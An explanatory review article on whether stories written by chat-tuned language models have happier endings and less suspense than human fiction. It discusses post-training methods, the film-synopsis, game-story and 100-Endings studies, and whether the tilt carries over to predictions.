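# Happy Endings in Stories Written by Chat-Tuned Language Models, and Whether the Same Tilt Affects Their Predictions

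## What chat-tuned models are and how their stories are compared with human ones

Chat-tuned language models are the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer first trains a network to predict text, then trains it further to answer requests. Stories written by these models tend to have happier endings and less suspense than stories by human authors. Whether the models' predictions about real life tilt the same way is a separate question. It matters in practice because some people now use a model as a consequence simulator, asking it to write out what would follow from a piece of advice or a plan.

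*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) compares the ending of Franz Kafka's very short story "Give It Up" with continuations by GPT-4, OpenAI's chat-tuned model of 2023. In the story, a man hurrying to the station early in the morning, in a town he doesn't know well, asks a policeman the way. The policeman smiles and asks whether he really wants to learn the way from him. In Kafka's ending, the policeman then tells him to give it up and turns away with a jerk. GPT-4 continued the story 100 times from just before that reply, and none of its continuations resembled Kafka's ending. The policeman sends the man to the second left in 50 of them and to the second right in 18, and in some he walks along to show the way. A bakery is a landmark in 16.

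This example is a single, famously strange story. Xu and colleagues chose it to show repetition, such as the recurring "second left", and did not count happy endings. They also compared a hundred model-written endings with one author's ending. A hundred human writers with the same opening might mostly have given the man directions too. The example illustrates the tendency, but measuring it requires a more extensive method.

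### From text predictor to assistant

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

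A base model has had only this training. If you give it Kafka's opening, it continues in any of the ways its training text makes likely, including bad ones. Its output still can't be treated as a clean sample of human writing. For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers added example instructions and reasoning traces late in base training to prepare the model for the training that follows.

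What follows is post-training, which turns the base model into a chat-tuned one. It has a handful of standard methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on requests paired with example answers, so the model learns to imitate the answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says this stage teaches format and the basis of instruction-following. The examples often come from other models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 among the sources of examples for the conversational version of Olmo 3 7B. If those older models tended to write happy endings, the new one could learn to do the same by imitating them.

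Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people who compare two answers to the same request and choose one. As the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lays out the procedure, a second network, the reward model, learns from these pairs to give each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. It usually does so under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in score:

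$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before this step. If the people who compare stories favour happy endings over bleak ones even slightly, the score can come to favour them too.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same sort of pairs but doesn't need a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, comparing both with the probabilities the model gave them before DPO training.

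Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives the model tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, and rewards correct results. Short stories have no answer key, but this stage may still affect how the model writes them. Ettinger and colleagues extended it to general chat, where another language model judges the responses, so the reward again depends on taste.

The order of the training stages varies between models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5 8B, another open model, has reinforcement learning before DPO and ends with a further alignment stage. It also covers a branch of Olmo 3 that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT. "The model after DPO" has therefore had different training in different model families, and a finding about one stage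 of one model does not automatically apply to the same stage of another.

Almost nobody trains a model specifically to tell stories. In their survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding*, Liu, Joshi and Dawson (2026) found that work on generating stories relies almost entirely on prompting. These studies nearly always use a general assistant, and any tilt in its stories is a by-product of training for other things.

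### Writing, continuing, predicting

Researchers have given models three tasks that are easy to run together.

In the first method, the model writes a story from a request. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 published short stories, had one model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to five others, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' stories are roughly 5,000 words each, and every one has a human counterpart with the same premise. However, an inferred prompt may leave out the darker parts of the original plot, in which case the five models never saw them.

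Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, based the model's stories more closely on human originals. They collected Wikipedia synopses of 819 lesser-known films, then asked GPT-4 to write a synopsis from the genre, a reworded title and reworded opening sentences. GPT-4 was still writing on request, but from an opening that the human author chose.

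The second task is continuation, in which the model receives the first part of an existing text and writes the rest. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut human stories at 40, 60, 80 and 90% of their length and had several versions of one model finish them. They could then compare each continuation with what the human author wrote from the same point. The opening also fixes the topic and tone, which limits how far the model can diverge, so Li and colleagues think their estimates are best treated as a lower bound.

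The third task is to predict a real outcome. The model gives a probability or writes one or more simulated courses of events (rollouts), and these are judged against what actually happened, regardless of style.

Some experiments resemble forecasting but are not quite the same. In *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model guessed how stories would end from the text so far. Because a writer chose the right answer, doing well would have shown that the model can anticipate writers, but not that it can anticipate loan defaults.

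### Valence, arousal, fortune, tension

"Positive" can mean several things in this literature, and the trouble starts when a result about one of them becomes a claim about another.

Valence is how positive or negative an expressed emotion is. Arousal is how intense it is, regardless of valence. *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) gives contentment a valence of 0.75 and an arousal of 0.22, and sadness −0.896 and −0.424, which makes sadness strongly negative and low in arousal. Most text studies get these numbers from the NRC-VAD lexicon, for which crowd workers rated about 20,000 English words.

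The two scales are distinct but not fully independent. *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) describes their relation in that lexicon as V-shaped, because extremely positive and extremely negative words usually have high arousal. *Ousiometrics* (2021) cites an older word study that found a mild correlation of the same kind. If a grim story's harshest sentence has a valence of −0.9 and a neutral sentence at 0 replaces it, the average valence rises even though nothing in the plot has improved. A muted text can therefore score as more positive, at least where the original was dark.

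A protagonist's fortune is how well things are going for them in the plot. Tian and colleagues asked trained annotators to sort synopses into seven arcs of rising and falling fortune, a scheme that goes back to the novelist Kurt Vonnegut. One pair, a human synopsis and one by GPT-4, starts from the horror film *The Dark and the Wicked*, in which two siblings return to their dying father's farm. In the human synopsis, the brother cuts his own throat and a demon takes the sister, and the annotators labeled the arc "Riches to Rags". In GPT-4's version, the siblings make amends for an ancestral theft of land, their father's breathing steadies, and the film closes on the ranch at sunset. The annotators labeled this arc "Man in a Hole", in which the protagonist gets into trouble and then out of it.

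Fortune and valence can differ, as when a character is cheerful on his way to a ruin he can't foresee. To measure valence, Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 supply three adjectives for the main character's emotions in each sentence, then looked those adjectives up in the lexicon. Their valence curve therefore follows what the character feels, while the arcs follow what happens to him.

Narrative tension is a reader's sustained uncertainty about how the story will turn out. Sui and colleagues turned this into a number. After each sentence a model writes 100 possible endings, and a second model checks which of them match the real one. The share that fail to match is the "no-rate":

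$$\text{no-rate}(i)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\mathbf{1}[\text{ending } j \text{ does not match}]$$

The no-rate was still 0.45 at a point 91% of the way through John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village". Strictly, the no-rate measures unpredictability, which Sui and colleagues treat as a precondition of tension. A story with a random ending would score very well without gripping readers.

Tension also differs from arousal. Sui and colleagues describe the manner of Lyudmila Petrushevskaya's "Poor Girl" as clinical and distanced, yet the story keeps its outcome hidden and has an average no-rate of 0.925. Tian and colleagues, however, treat their arousal curve as a measure of suspense. Both groups report that models write with less suspense than people do, but they measured different things.

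The four endings in the table are invented. In each, a mechanic has borrowed against his house to open a second garage and must repay the bank by Friday at five.

| | Tense | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Happy** | At ten to five he is four hundred short and the clerk has her keys out. A customer he had written off comes in with an envelope. He counts it on the counter, then counts it again. It is enough. | Trade picked up in the spring. He paid the bank a month early, and both garages did well. |
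| **Sad** | At ten to five the customer comes in with the envelope. He counts it twice, and it is four hundred short. He rings his sister. The clerk watches the clock while it rings, and rings out, and then she locks the door. | Trade did not pick up. The bank took the house in June, and he moved in with his sister. |

All four combinations are easy to write, so a study that establishes one property has not established the other. If post-training moved a model from the sad, tense ending to the sad, flat one, its stories would lose their suspense, but the mechanic would still lose his house. That would be flattening without a happy-ending bias. A move to the happy, tense ending instead would introduce the bias but keep the suspense.

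### Compared with what?

A model's stories can only be called "too happy" relative to some reference. Happy-ending bias is the difference $h_{\text{model}}-h_{\text{ref}}$, where $h$ is the proportion of stories with a good final outcome and "ref" is the set the researcher chose for comparison. Common references are human fiction, the base model, and real events.

Stories by chat-tuned models are usually compared with human fiction, which varies by source. Li and colleagues used stories from *The New Yorker*, stories by recruited writers in guided workshops, and stories from StoryStar, a self-publishing site. An emotion classifier labelled about 41% of sentences in the *New Yorker* stories as surprise, curiosity or conflict, against about 26% for the workshop stories and 23% for StoryStar. Model stories that scored 25% would therefore seem muted next to the *New Yorker* stories but typical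 of StoryStar.

The base model is the right comparison for measuring what post-training did, since it shares the tuned model's architecture and pretraining, but it is a poor stand-in for human authors. In continuations of *New Yorker* stories, Li and colleagues found conflict in about 47% of the base model's sentences and about 20% of the human ones, so a tuned model could have less than half as much conflict as its base and still match the humans. The procedure also gives the base model only the story opening, while the tuned versions get it inside a chat format with an instruction, so the first step of the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the format.

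A model's predictions are optimistic if it gives good outcomes a higher probability than their real frequency, so only a comparison with real events can reveal this optimism. Suppose 60 of every 100 mechanics in our man's position pay the bank on time (an invented figure). A model that gives each of them a 75% chance of doing so is optimistic by 15 percentage points. The gap would be the same whether the mechanics in the model's stories always paid or never did.

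Fiction can't replace those frequencies, because authors tend to write about the day something goes wrong. GPT-4's helpful policemen look naive next to Kafka's, who answers a request for directions to the station with "Give it up!" But they are probably close to how real policemen respond, so a model that put much weight on Kafka's ending would make worse predictions.

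## Happy endings and good fortune

Few researchers have measured happy-ending bias, which requires sorting the endings of a model's stories and of a comparison set by the same rule. Tian and colleagues published the most careful count in 2024, using film synopses written by people and by GPT-4, and later writers rely on it heavily.

### Counting endings in film synopses

Tian and colleagues compared 819 human-written synopses of films from the 2020s with GPT-4 synopses of about the same length. To keep GPT-4 from reproducing a plot it had memorized, they removed famous films, using a long Wikipedia page as a sign of fame, and had the names and places in each opening changed.

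Sixteen annotators read 440 of the resulting 1,638 synopses, with three annotators assigned to each synopsis. Every annotator had an English degree, was studying for one, or had analyzed stories before. They chose from seven story arcs. Four end well for the protagonist: Rags to Riches (a steady rise), Man in a Hole (trouble, then a way out), Double Man in a Hole (that pattern twice) and Cinderella (a rise, a fall and a bigger rise). The other three end badly: Riches to Rags (a steady decline), Icarus (a rise, then a sharp fall) and Oedipus (a fall, a recovery and a worse fall).

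Riches to Rags made up 14.6% of the human synopses and 1.3% of GPT-4's, and Oedipus made up 9.3% and 1.7%. Rags to Riches was more common in GPT-4's synopses, at 13.0% compared with 4.4% of the human ones.

Every arc ends either well or badly, so the bias toward happy endings equals the drop in the share of bad endings from human stories to GPT-4's. Riches to Rags and Oedipus make up 23.9% of the human stories and 3.0% of GPT-4's, a bias of about 21 percentage points. Icarus also ends badly, and including it would raise or lower that figure, depending on whether humans or GPT-4 used it more. If the 440 synopses split evenly between human and machine, Riches to Rags and Oedipus account for about 53 human stories and 7 by GPT-4, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

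Man in a Hole is also the most common arc among the human writers, and GPT-4 used it more than half the time. At least in this respect, GPT-4 exaggerated a human tendency.

Deciding on an arc takes judgment, and the annotators' agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Most of the confusion probably doesn't affect how the endings were classified, because every pair of arcs that Tian and colleagues list as easily mixed up ends the same way. For example, Man in a Hole and Cinderella both end well, while Riches to Rags and Oedipus both end badly.

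### An early climax and a long, pleasant aftermath

The annotators also marked the sentences where five turning points occur: an opportunity, a change of plans, a point of no return, a major setback and a climax. The first three came at about the same place in human and GPT-4 synopses, but GPT-4's major setbacks and climaxes came noticeably earlier.

The two synopses of the horror film *The Dark and the Wicked* show how this affects a plot. The human synopsis has 32 sentences, with the setback in sentence 25 and the climax in sentence 28. In the last four sentences, the brother and father die and the demon captures the sister. GPT-4's version has 31 sentences, with the setback in sentence 17 and the climax in sentence 22, where the father's breathing begins to steady. In the remaining nine sentences, the nights grow calm, the neighbors hail the siblings as brave warriors and help restore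 the ranch, and laughter fills the place.

GPT-4's synopses also had higher valence and lower arousal on average than the human ones, and both gaps widened from the midpoint to the end. You'd expect this if the endings differ, but it isn't fully independent evidence. A story that reaches its climax early has more room for positive sentences afterward, which raise valence in the second half even if the final outcome is no better.

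Another weakness is that GPT-4 chose the emotion adjectives for both its own synopses and the human ones. If its labels are slightly too positive for every story, both curves shift and the comparison may still hold, but if the bias differs between its own synopses and the human ones, the comparison is off by an unknown amount. People assigned the arcs, so the arc shares don't have this weakness and are the better evidence for a tilt in outcomes.

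The human-annotated comparison covers only one model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, though Tian and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly. The texts are synopses averaging about 700 words, and a synopsis has to say how things turn out. A short story can end unresolved, and the seven arcs have no category for that.

### A hundred quests, a hundred victories

Two studies from 2023 examined endings more directly, using stories for games. In *Journey of ChatGPT from Prompts to Stories in Games*, Taveekitworachai, Gursesli and colleagues had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write 100 stories for a fantasy action role-playing game. The prompt set a length of about 300 words, listed places and types of characters to include, and asked for an ending without specifying what kind. ChatGPT then classified each ending as positive, negative or neutral, and labeled all 100 positive.

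The result is very lopsided, but 100 out of 100 doesn't mean that other endings never occur. A model that writes them 3% of the time would produce a run like this about one time in twenty, since $0.97^{100}\approx 0.05$.

We can't tell how much bias this shows, because there were no human stories to compare it with. The heroes usually win in games of this sort. If human writers given the same list of mages and mountains wrote happy endings 95 times in 100 (an invented figure), ChatGPT's bias would be five points, far less than GPT-4's on films.

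In *What Is Waiting for Us at the End?*, Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) extended the test to GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and again found a notable tilt toward positive endings. When classifying the stories, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to use categories that weren't in the instructions, so the result of such a count depends partly on which model classifies the stories.

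### Asking for a different ending

ChatGPT had no difficulty writing sad endings when asked. In the first game study, it wrote 100 more stories with instructions to end negatively and 100 with instructions to end positively, and it classified every one as the kind requested. But of 100 stories meant to end neutrally, 81 did and the other 19 ended positively.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues take the 19 as a sign that the bias persists even against instructions. They may be right, since all the misses went in the same direction. But ChatGPT both wrote and judged the stories, so the 19 could also be neutral endings that it misread, as the researchers acknowledge. It also isn't obvious what a neutral ending to a heroic quest would be. If the kingdom survives and the adventurers go home, a human judge might well call that positive too.

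Tian and colleagues told GPT-4 which story arc to write, how many rises and falls it should contain, and how the protagonist should start and finish. GPT-4 produced the requested arc 54% of the time on average.

| Requested arc | Ending | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a Hole | good | 71% |
| Icarus | bad | 67% |
| Oedipus | bad | 64% |
| Rags to Riches | good | 57% |
| Double Man in a Hole | good | 54% |
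| Riches to Rags | bad | 33% |
| Cinderella | good | 33% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that models struggle with negative plots, among other things, citing Riches to Rags as an example. Their figures don't really support this. The three arcs that end badly average 55% and the four that end well average 54%. GPT-4 did equally poorly on one sad arc and one happy arc, and its second- and third-best results were for arcs that end in disaster. It seems to have had trouble with particular arc shapes. Some of the failed attempts at Riches to Rags may also have ended badly, but by a less direct route.

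Taken with the 100 sad game stories, this suggests that the bias mainly affects what a model writes when nobody specifies an ending. A model given only a premise will probably write a happy ending, though it will often write a tragedy if asked for one.

A story can follow its instructions and still end on a consoling note. One annotator complained about a story in which nearly everyone suffers a life-altering tragedy and the main character goes to jail. It closes with the thought that "the deepest falls lead to the most poignant tales," which presents the suffering as worthwhile. A label for the story's arc would reflect the bad outcome, while a sentiment score for the final sentence might reflect the consolation. Other stories ended badly without softening it. In one, a woman in white leads a man called Tom through a burning manor, and he realizes too late that she isn't leading him to safety.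 An annotator liked it because it was so unexpected from an AI.

Specifying arcs also made the stories less alike. Annotators compared sets of these stories with sets GPT-4 wrote by expanding its own outlines, without specified arcs. They judged the arc-guided set more diverse overall in 68% of comparisons and the other set more diverse in 23%. The arc-guided stories varied much more in theme and type of conflict, but no more in setting.

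In a separate experiment, GPT-4 received definitions of the point of no return, the major setback and the climax, and had to mark all three in its outline before writing. Annotators ranked the resulting story against one written from a plain outline and one whose setback and climax came from a human writer. For suspense, they ranked the version with GPT-4's own turning points first 48.3% of the time, the one with human turning points 46.1%, and the plain-outline version 7.9%. The human turning points sometimes made the plot illogical, which may be why they didn't help more. A few definitions in the prompt can therefore make GPT-4's stories a good deal less dull than usual, but the experiment ranked only suspense, emotional effect and overall preference, not whether the endings got sadder.

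### Cheerful texts and cheerful morals

Two other studies look at tone and message more than at outcomes. For *Prompting AI in Co-Creation* (2025), Colloca and Rezwana recruited 100 people online and gave them the start of a children's story in which seven-year-old Alice, whose parents have just gone out, wants to go on an adventure with her dog Lola. Participants had seven minutes to continue the story and get ChatGPT-3.5 to finish or improve it. A commercial sentiment tool then scored what each participant had typed and what ChatGPT returned, from −1 to 1.

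| | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people typed | 44 | 27 | 29 |
| ChatGPT's response | 58 | 37 | 5 |

Colloca and Rezwana describe ChatGPT as often amplifying users' positivity. Nearly half the responses scored more than 0.25 higher than their prompts, although 19% were more negative. Few negative texts remained, as their number fell by 24 while positive texts rose by 14 and neutral ones by 10. A model that only toned down the frightening parts would produce some of this shift, even if Alice's day went no better.

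The study also compares prompts with finished texts. A prompt might be an instruction plus half a story, possibly one that stops while Lola the dog is still missing. If a second group of people had finished the stories, they would presumably also have written endings in which the dog is found. Without that group, we can't tell from the study how much of the change is specific to ChatGPT.

Beguš (2023), in *Experimental narratives*, had people and models write from the same premise, in which a human creates an artificial human and then someone falls in love with it. The lover is the creator in one version and someone else in the other. In June 2019, before chatbots could have helped them, 250 American crowdworkers continued the story. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote 40 continuations each in March 2023.

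Beguš found that the models' stories were overwhelmingly positive about the technology, and that the love affair fails in only a few. The stories usually end with a moral, which tends to be that love knows no boundaries. In the GPT-4 story she goes through paragraph by paragraph, the inventor and her creation defeat a sinister organization, and the public comes to see them as a symbol of hope.

The crowdworkers' stories were less predictable. In one, a man called Robert lives quietly with his android, Sarah, until he dies in his sleep. Sarah calls the fire department, erases her memories of him and shuts down, and his son's family gets a nanny. In another, a woman builds the perfect man and a man builds the perfect woman, and the two creations meet while shopping and run off together. In a third, a scientist named Louis sells his android to a lonely buyer for 50 million dollars, has the buyer's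 car sabotaged, takes the android back and lives happily ever after in Bermuda.

Whether these plots end happily depends on the rule for sorting endings. A label based on the protagonist's arc would count Louis's story as a success, despite the buyer's death. The runaway androids end up happy but their makers don't, so the label depends on whose ending is counted. Beguš's descriptions suggest that the models' stories are seldom this hard to classify, since their good endings are good for nearly everyone.

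She doesn't count the endings, however, so her study supports a general impression but doesn't give a percentage. Her premise is also unusual, because developers train chat models in how to talk about AI, which could lead the models to write happier outcomes for artificial lovers than for other characters. When she repeated the exercise in May 2024, GPT-4 used more dialogue and sometimes opened in the middle of a scene, but the old features were still common. Fifty stories by Llama 3 70B, a later open model from Meta, were almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's, including in their positive conclusions about technology.

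### Where the tilt might come from

Tian and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have pushed GPT-4 toward a positive, helpful manner. Colloca and Rezwana make a similar suggestion, and Taveekitworachai and colleagues name both RLHF and a surplus of happy stories in the training data as possible causes. These are all guesses, since none of the studies included a base model and so could not compare the same model before and after tuning. Li and colleagues later made that comparison for emotional and thematic variation.

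Tian's paper also suggests that models write weak plots because they don't understand plots well. When asked to find the sentence that contains a given turning point, GPT-4 matched the expert annotations 25% of the time, compared with 47% for people. Poor understanding might explain weak setbacks, but it doesn't explain why the errors in the finished stories would favor the hero.

A model could also write more happy endings than people do just by always picking the most common ending, even if it had no preference for happy ones. Suppose three quarters of human stories from some premise end well (again an invented figure). Such a model would end all of its stories from that premise well, a happy-ending bias of 25 percentage points.

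Models do exaggerate in other ways. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines 20,000 stories by four current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. In 88.3% of them, at least one of 11 words appears, including characters' names, places and professions. In the data used for post-training Olmo 3, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories, or about 4%, contain any of those words. So a habit can be very common in a model's output even when it is rare in the examples the model learned from, and counting the happy stories in the training data would not be enough to explain happy endings.

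Story premises that usually lead to unhappy endings would help tell these explanations apart. Given such a premise, a model that follows the majority should write unhappy endings more often than people do, while a model with a real leaning toward good fortune should write them less often. GPT-4's rescue of the family in *The Dark and the Wicked* fits a leaning toward good fortune, but it's only one film. Breaking down Tian's arcs by genre, with horror as its own category, would be an easy first step.

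### Newer models

There seems to be no published count of good and bad endings for models from 2025 and 2026, although a search could easily miss one. Recent writing on the subject still relies on results from GPT-4. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues cite Tian's study for the finding that model stories have uniformly high valence and low arousal. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) quotes the study's phrase "homogeneously positive" as evidence about AI fiction in general. Neither citation adds a new measurement, and the human-annotated story arcs in Tian's study all come from a June 2023 model.

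Researchers have kept studying model-written stories, but they have measured things other than whether the endings are happy. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with human stories from a Reddit writing forum and found that the models' plots were more alike than the human ones. Neither raising the randomness of the output nor telling the models what to avoid solved this. If the similarity extends to endings, today's models may favor happy ones as heavily as GPT-4 did, but similar endings could also be unhappy. Sui and colleagues measured how predictable endings are.

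The closest recent result comes from *CASPER in the Machine* (2026), which reports that most human stories in its comparison leave something about the character unsettled at the end, while model-written characters more often reach a definite conclusion. Model-written characters are also more likely to change during the story, for instance from sad to joyful. More definite conclusions don't necessarily mean happier endings, because a definite conclusion can be sad.

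## Missing conflict and early resolution

A story can lose its tension without getting happier. Of the five models that Russell and colleagues compared with human authors, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the tidiest endings and also the bleakest settings, with 88% of its stories labeled bleak and oppressive. Halfway through such a story, a reader may already know that it will end in disaster. Tension depends on how early the reader can predict the outcome, while happy-ending bias concerns which outcome the writer picks, so counting good and bad endings won't reveal a lack of tension.

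The most direct attempt to measure this is Sui and colleagues' 100-Endings method. Its score, the no-rate, is the share of guessed endings that don't match the real one.

### How 100-Endings works

A program splits a story into sentences and stops after most of them, from 10% to 99% of the way through. At each stop, it gives the text so far to Qwen3-32B, an open chat-tuned model from Alibaba, and prompts it to describe the events of the ending rather than write finished prose. It does this 100 separate times, with sampling set to be somewhat more random than the model's own probabilities so that the guesses vary. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then compares each guess with the rest of the real story and outputs yes or no for whether the guess matches.

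The mechanic who has to repay the bank by Friday at five keeps his house in both the flat and the tense version of the story. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the program stops each version four times and makes 100 guesses at each stop. In the flat version, where trade picks up in the spring, 50, 20, 10 and 0 guesses miss, so the no-rates are 0.50, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, which average 0.20. In the tense version, with the customer and his envelope, 50, 60, 80 and 50 guesses miss, and the average is 0.60.

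Besides this mean, Sui and colleagues report three other figures. The late no-rate averages only the stops in the last fifth of the story. Retention is the share of each peak in the curve that is left at the lowest of the next ten stops, so a peak of 0.80 that drops to 0.40 has a retention of 50%. The inflection rate is the share of stops where the curve sharply changes direction.

A story can score low on one of these measures and high on another. In Joy Williams's "The Fellow", someone staying at a writers' retreat disappears during a flood, and a dog starts talking. Its mean no-rate is only 0.403, since little happens in the plot, but its inflection rate is high, at 0.339, because each small revelation makes the ending guessable until the next one undermines the guess.

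### Magazine fiction and the leaderboard

Sui and colleagues applied the method to 261 *New Yorker* stories from 1945 to 2019 and to two amateur collections, Tell Me a Story (from guided workshops) and StoryStar (self-published online). The model-written stories came from the top ten models on EQ-Bench's creative-writing leaderboard. There, each model writes from 32 prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4 rates the results on 22 criteria, which combine into a score out of 100.

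| | Mean no-rate | Late no-rate | Retention | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% | 78.6 |
| Tell Me a Story | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% | 60.9 |
| StoryStar | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% | 45.8 |
| Top ten models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% | 81.9 |

The models rank first on EQ-Bench but last on every other measure. Nearly four in five guesses are correct in the final fifth of a model's story, compared with about two in five for *New Yorker* stories. This fits the early climaxes in GPT-4's film synopses.

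The models' mean no-rate is barely below StoryStar's. The difference was about 0.01 when Sui and colleagues held the number of sentences constant. By this measure, the average model story is roughly as predictable as one an amateur posted online, and the models fall clearly behind the amateurs only near the end.

Sui and colleagues think it is implausible that a model writing in one pass could surpass fiction that professionals revise for months, so they conclude that EQ-Bench's criteria omit something. None of the 22 criteria measures tension directly. Eight are closely related to it, including one that lowers a story's score if the ending is more positive than the rest of the story justifies. GPT-5.2 beats the *New Yorker* on those eight as well, by 83.9 to 78.4. The magazine's overall score comes from only 53 stories and has a margin of error of about four points, so the ten models' three-point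 lead could partly be noise, though GPT-5.2's lead is harder to dismiss as such.

They also count it in favor of 100-Endings that it ranks the *New Yorker* first. That's a reasonable sanity check, but it means the ranking can't also be independent proof that models write with less tension. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring individual features of a narrative separately rather than using a single benchmark of quality, and the two rankings here are a good reason to do so.

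### Predictable to whom?

The predictor, Qwen3, is a chat-tuned model. Sui and colleagues used it only for evaluation, so it wasn't predicting the endings of its own stories. But different chat-tuned models share many tendencies, such as the names and professions that recur in stories by models from four developers. Qwen3 may predict another model's ending correctly because it would have written the same one. This would make model stories look more predictable than a person who had never read one would find them.

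Qwen3-32B made all the predictions, with no other model or people for comparison. It would be useful to repeat them with a base model, which has had no post-training. Memorization probably biases the results in the other direction, because some *New Yorker* stories are famous, and if Qwen has memorized their endings, their no-rates are too low.

A check in the appendices strengthens the worry about shared habits. Two other models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated how varied Qwen's 100 guesses were on a scale from 1 to 5, for 200 *New Yorker* stories and 200 model stories. DeepSeek's averages were 3.04 and 2.98, and Gemini's were 3.92 for both. If varied guesses are a sign of uncertainty, Qwen was just as uncertain about the model stories but was right more often. Sui and colleagues conclude that model stories constrain their endings more tightly, but tighter constraints should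 have made the guesses more alike. The ratings are coarse, however. A hundred endings can differ in every detail and still all have the couple get together, and that shared outcome is what lowers the no-rate.

The score also depends on which ending the predictor guesses most often. Suppose the mechanic's story has reached ten to five on Friday, and 70 of Qwen's 100 endings have him paying in time (again an invented figure). The no-rate at that point is 0.30 if the author lets him pay and 0.70 if he loses his house, even though the text so far and the reader's uncertainty are the same in both cases. A predictor that leans toward happy endings will give higher scores to stories with sad endings. If human authors write more of those, part of the measured gap in tension comes from how the stories end. Sorting Qwen's guesses into good and bad endings would show how large this effect is.

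#### Length and genre

The *New Yorker* stories average about 3,400 words and the model stories about 1,400, but Sui and colleagues found that length doesn't account for the ranking. In every length band, the magazine has the highest late no-rate. The models have the lowest in all but the 1,070–1,789-word band, where StoryStar is slightly lower. But the gap between the magazine and the models varies a great deal from band to band, as the late no-rates show (number of stories in brackets).

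| Words | *New Yorker* | Top ten models |
|---|---|---|
| 94–1,070 | 0.328 (6) | 0.177 (151) |
| 1,070–1,789 | 0.325 (26) | 0.222 (107) |
| 1,789–3,125 | 0.551 (69) | 0.295 (57) |
| 3,125–4,977 | 0.687 (160) | 0.307 (5) |

Most of the *New Yorker* stories are in the longest length band, while most of the model stories are in the shortest. If the *New Yorker* stories had the same mix of lengths as the model stories, their late no-rate would be about 0.37, and the gap would shrink from 0.39 to about 0.16. This estimate is rough because it relies heavily on six very short *New Yorker* stories. Length would matter because a typical *New Yorker* story has nearly 700 words left after the 80% mark in which to surprise a reader, while a typical model story has fewer than 300.

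Length affects the mean no-rate in another way, because the judge model receives at most 2,000 words of the real continuation. In a *New Yorker* story of average length, those words don't include the ending until about 40% of the way through, so before then a correct guess can count as a miss. The model stories are usually short enough for the judge to receive the ending from the start. *New Yorker* stories under 2,000 words, which avoid this problem, have a mean no-rate of 0.696. That is still higher than the models' 0.630, but the gap is only half as large as in the headline figures.

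Genre seems to matter less. Within the *New Yorker* set, it explains only 2.8% of the variation in no-rate. The clearest matched comparison is for love stories, where the magazine averages 0.746 and the models 0.564. For ghost and horror stories, the averages are 0.680 and 0.665, but the magazine set has only five such stories, too few to conclude much.

#### What human readers made of it

Five humanities scholars read six of the stories and rated from 1 to 5 how well each one held its tension. The rank correlation between their average ratings and the no-rate was 0.657. With six stories, that isn't statistically significant ($p=0.156$), and the 95% interval runs from −0.50 to 1.00. Two of the stories have almost the same no-rate, 0.865 and 0.858, but the scholars gave the first an average of 2.6 and the second 4.8, so unpredictability alone clearly wasn't enough to hold their interest. Models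 wrote all six stories, so the ratings can't show whether readers find the *New Yorker* stories more tense.

Three of the scholars then checked 600 of the guessed endings, with two scholars checking each one. The two agreed 70.5% of the time, and when they did, the judge model gave the same answer in 68.3% of cases. The judge did worse late in the stories, and the late no-rate depends on its verdicts there. Cohen's kappa for the late verdicts was 0.271 between the judge and the scholars, compared with 0.495 between the scholars.

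The scholars and the judge also applied different rules. The scholars could accept a guess only if the specific event happened in the real continuation. The judge's prompt allowed it to accept a guess based on similar characters, similar types of events or a matching emotional arc. That may be why the judge wrongly accepted 88 guesses and wrongly rejected only 46.

100-Endings gives good evidence that one chat-tuned model can predict the endings of other models' stories more easily than those of *New Yorker* stories. Human readers plausibly can too, but nobody has tested that with this method yet.

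### Getting a model to hold back

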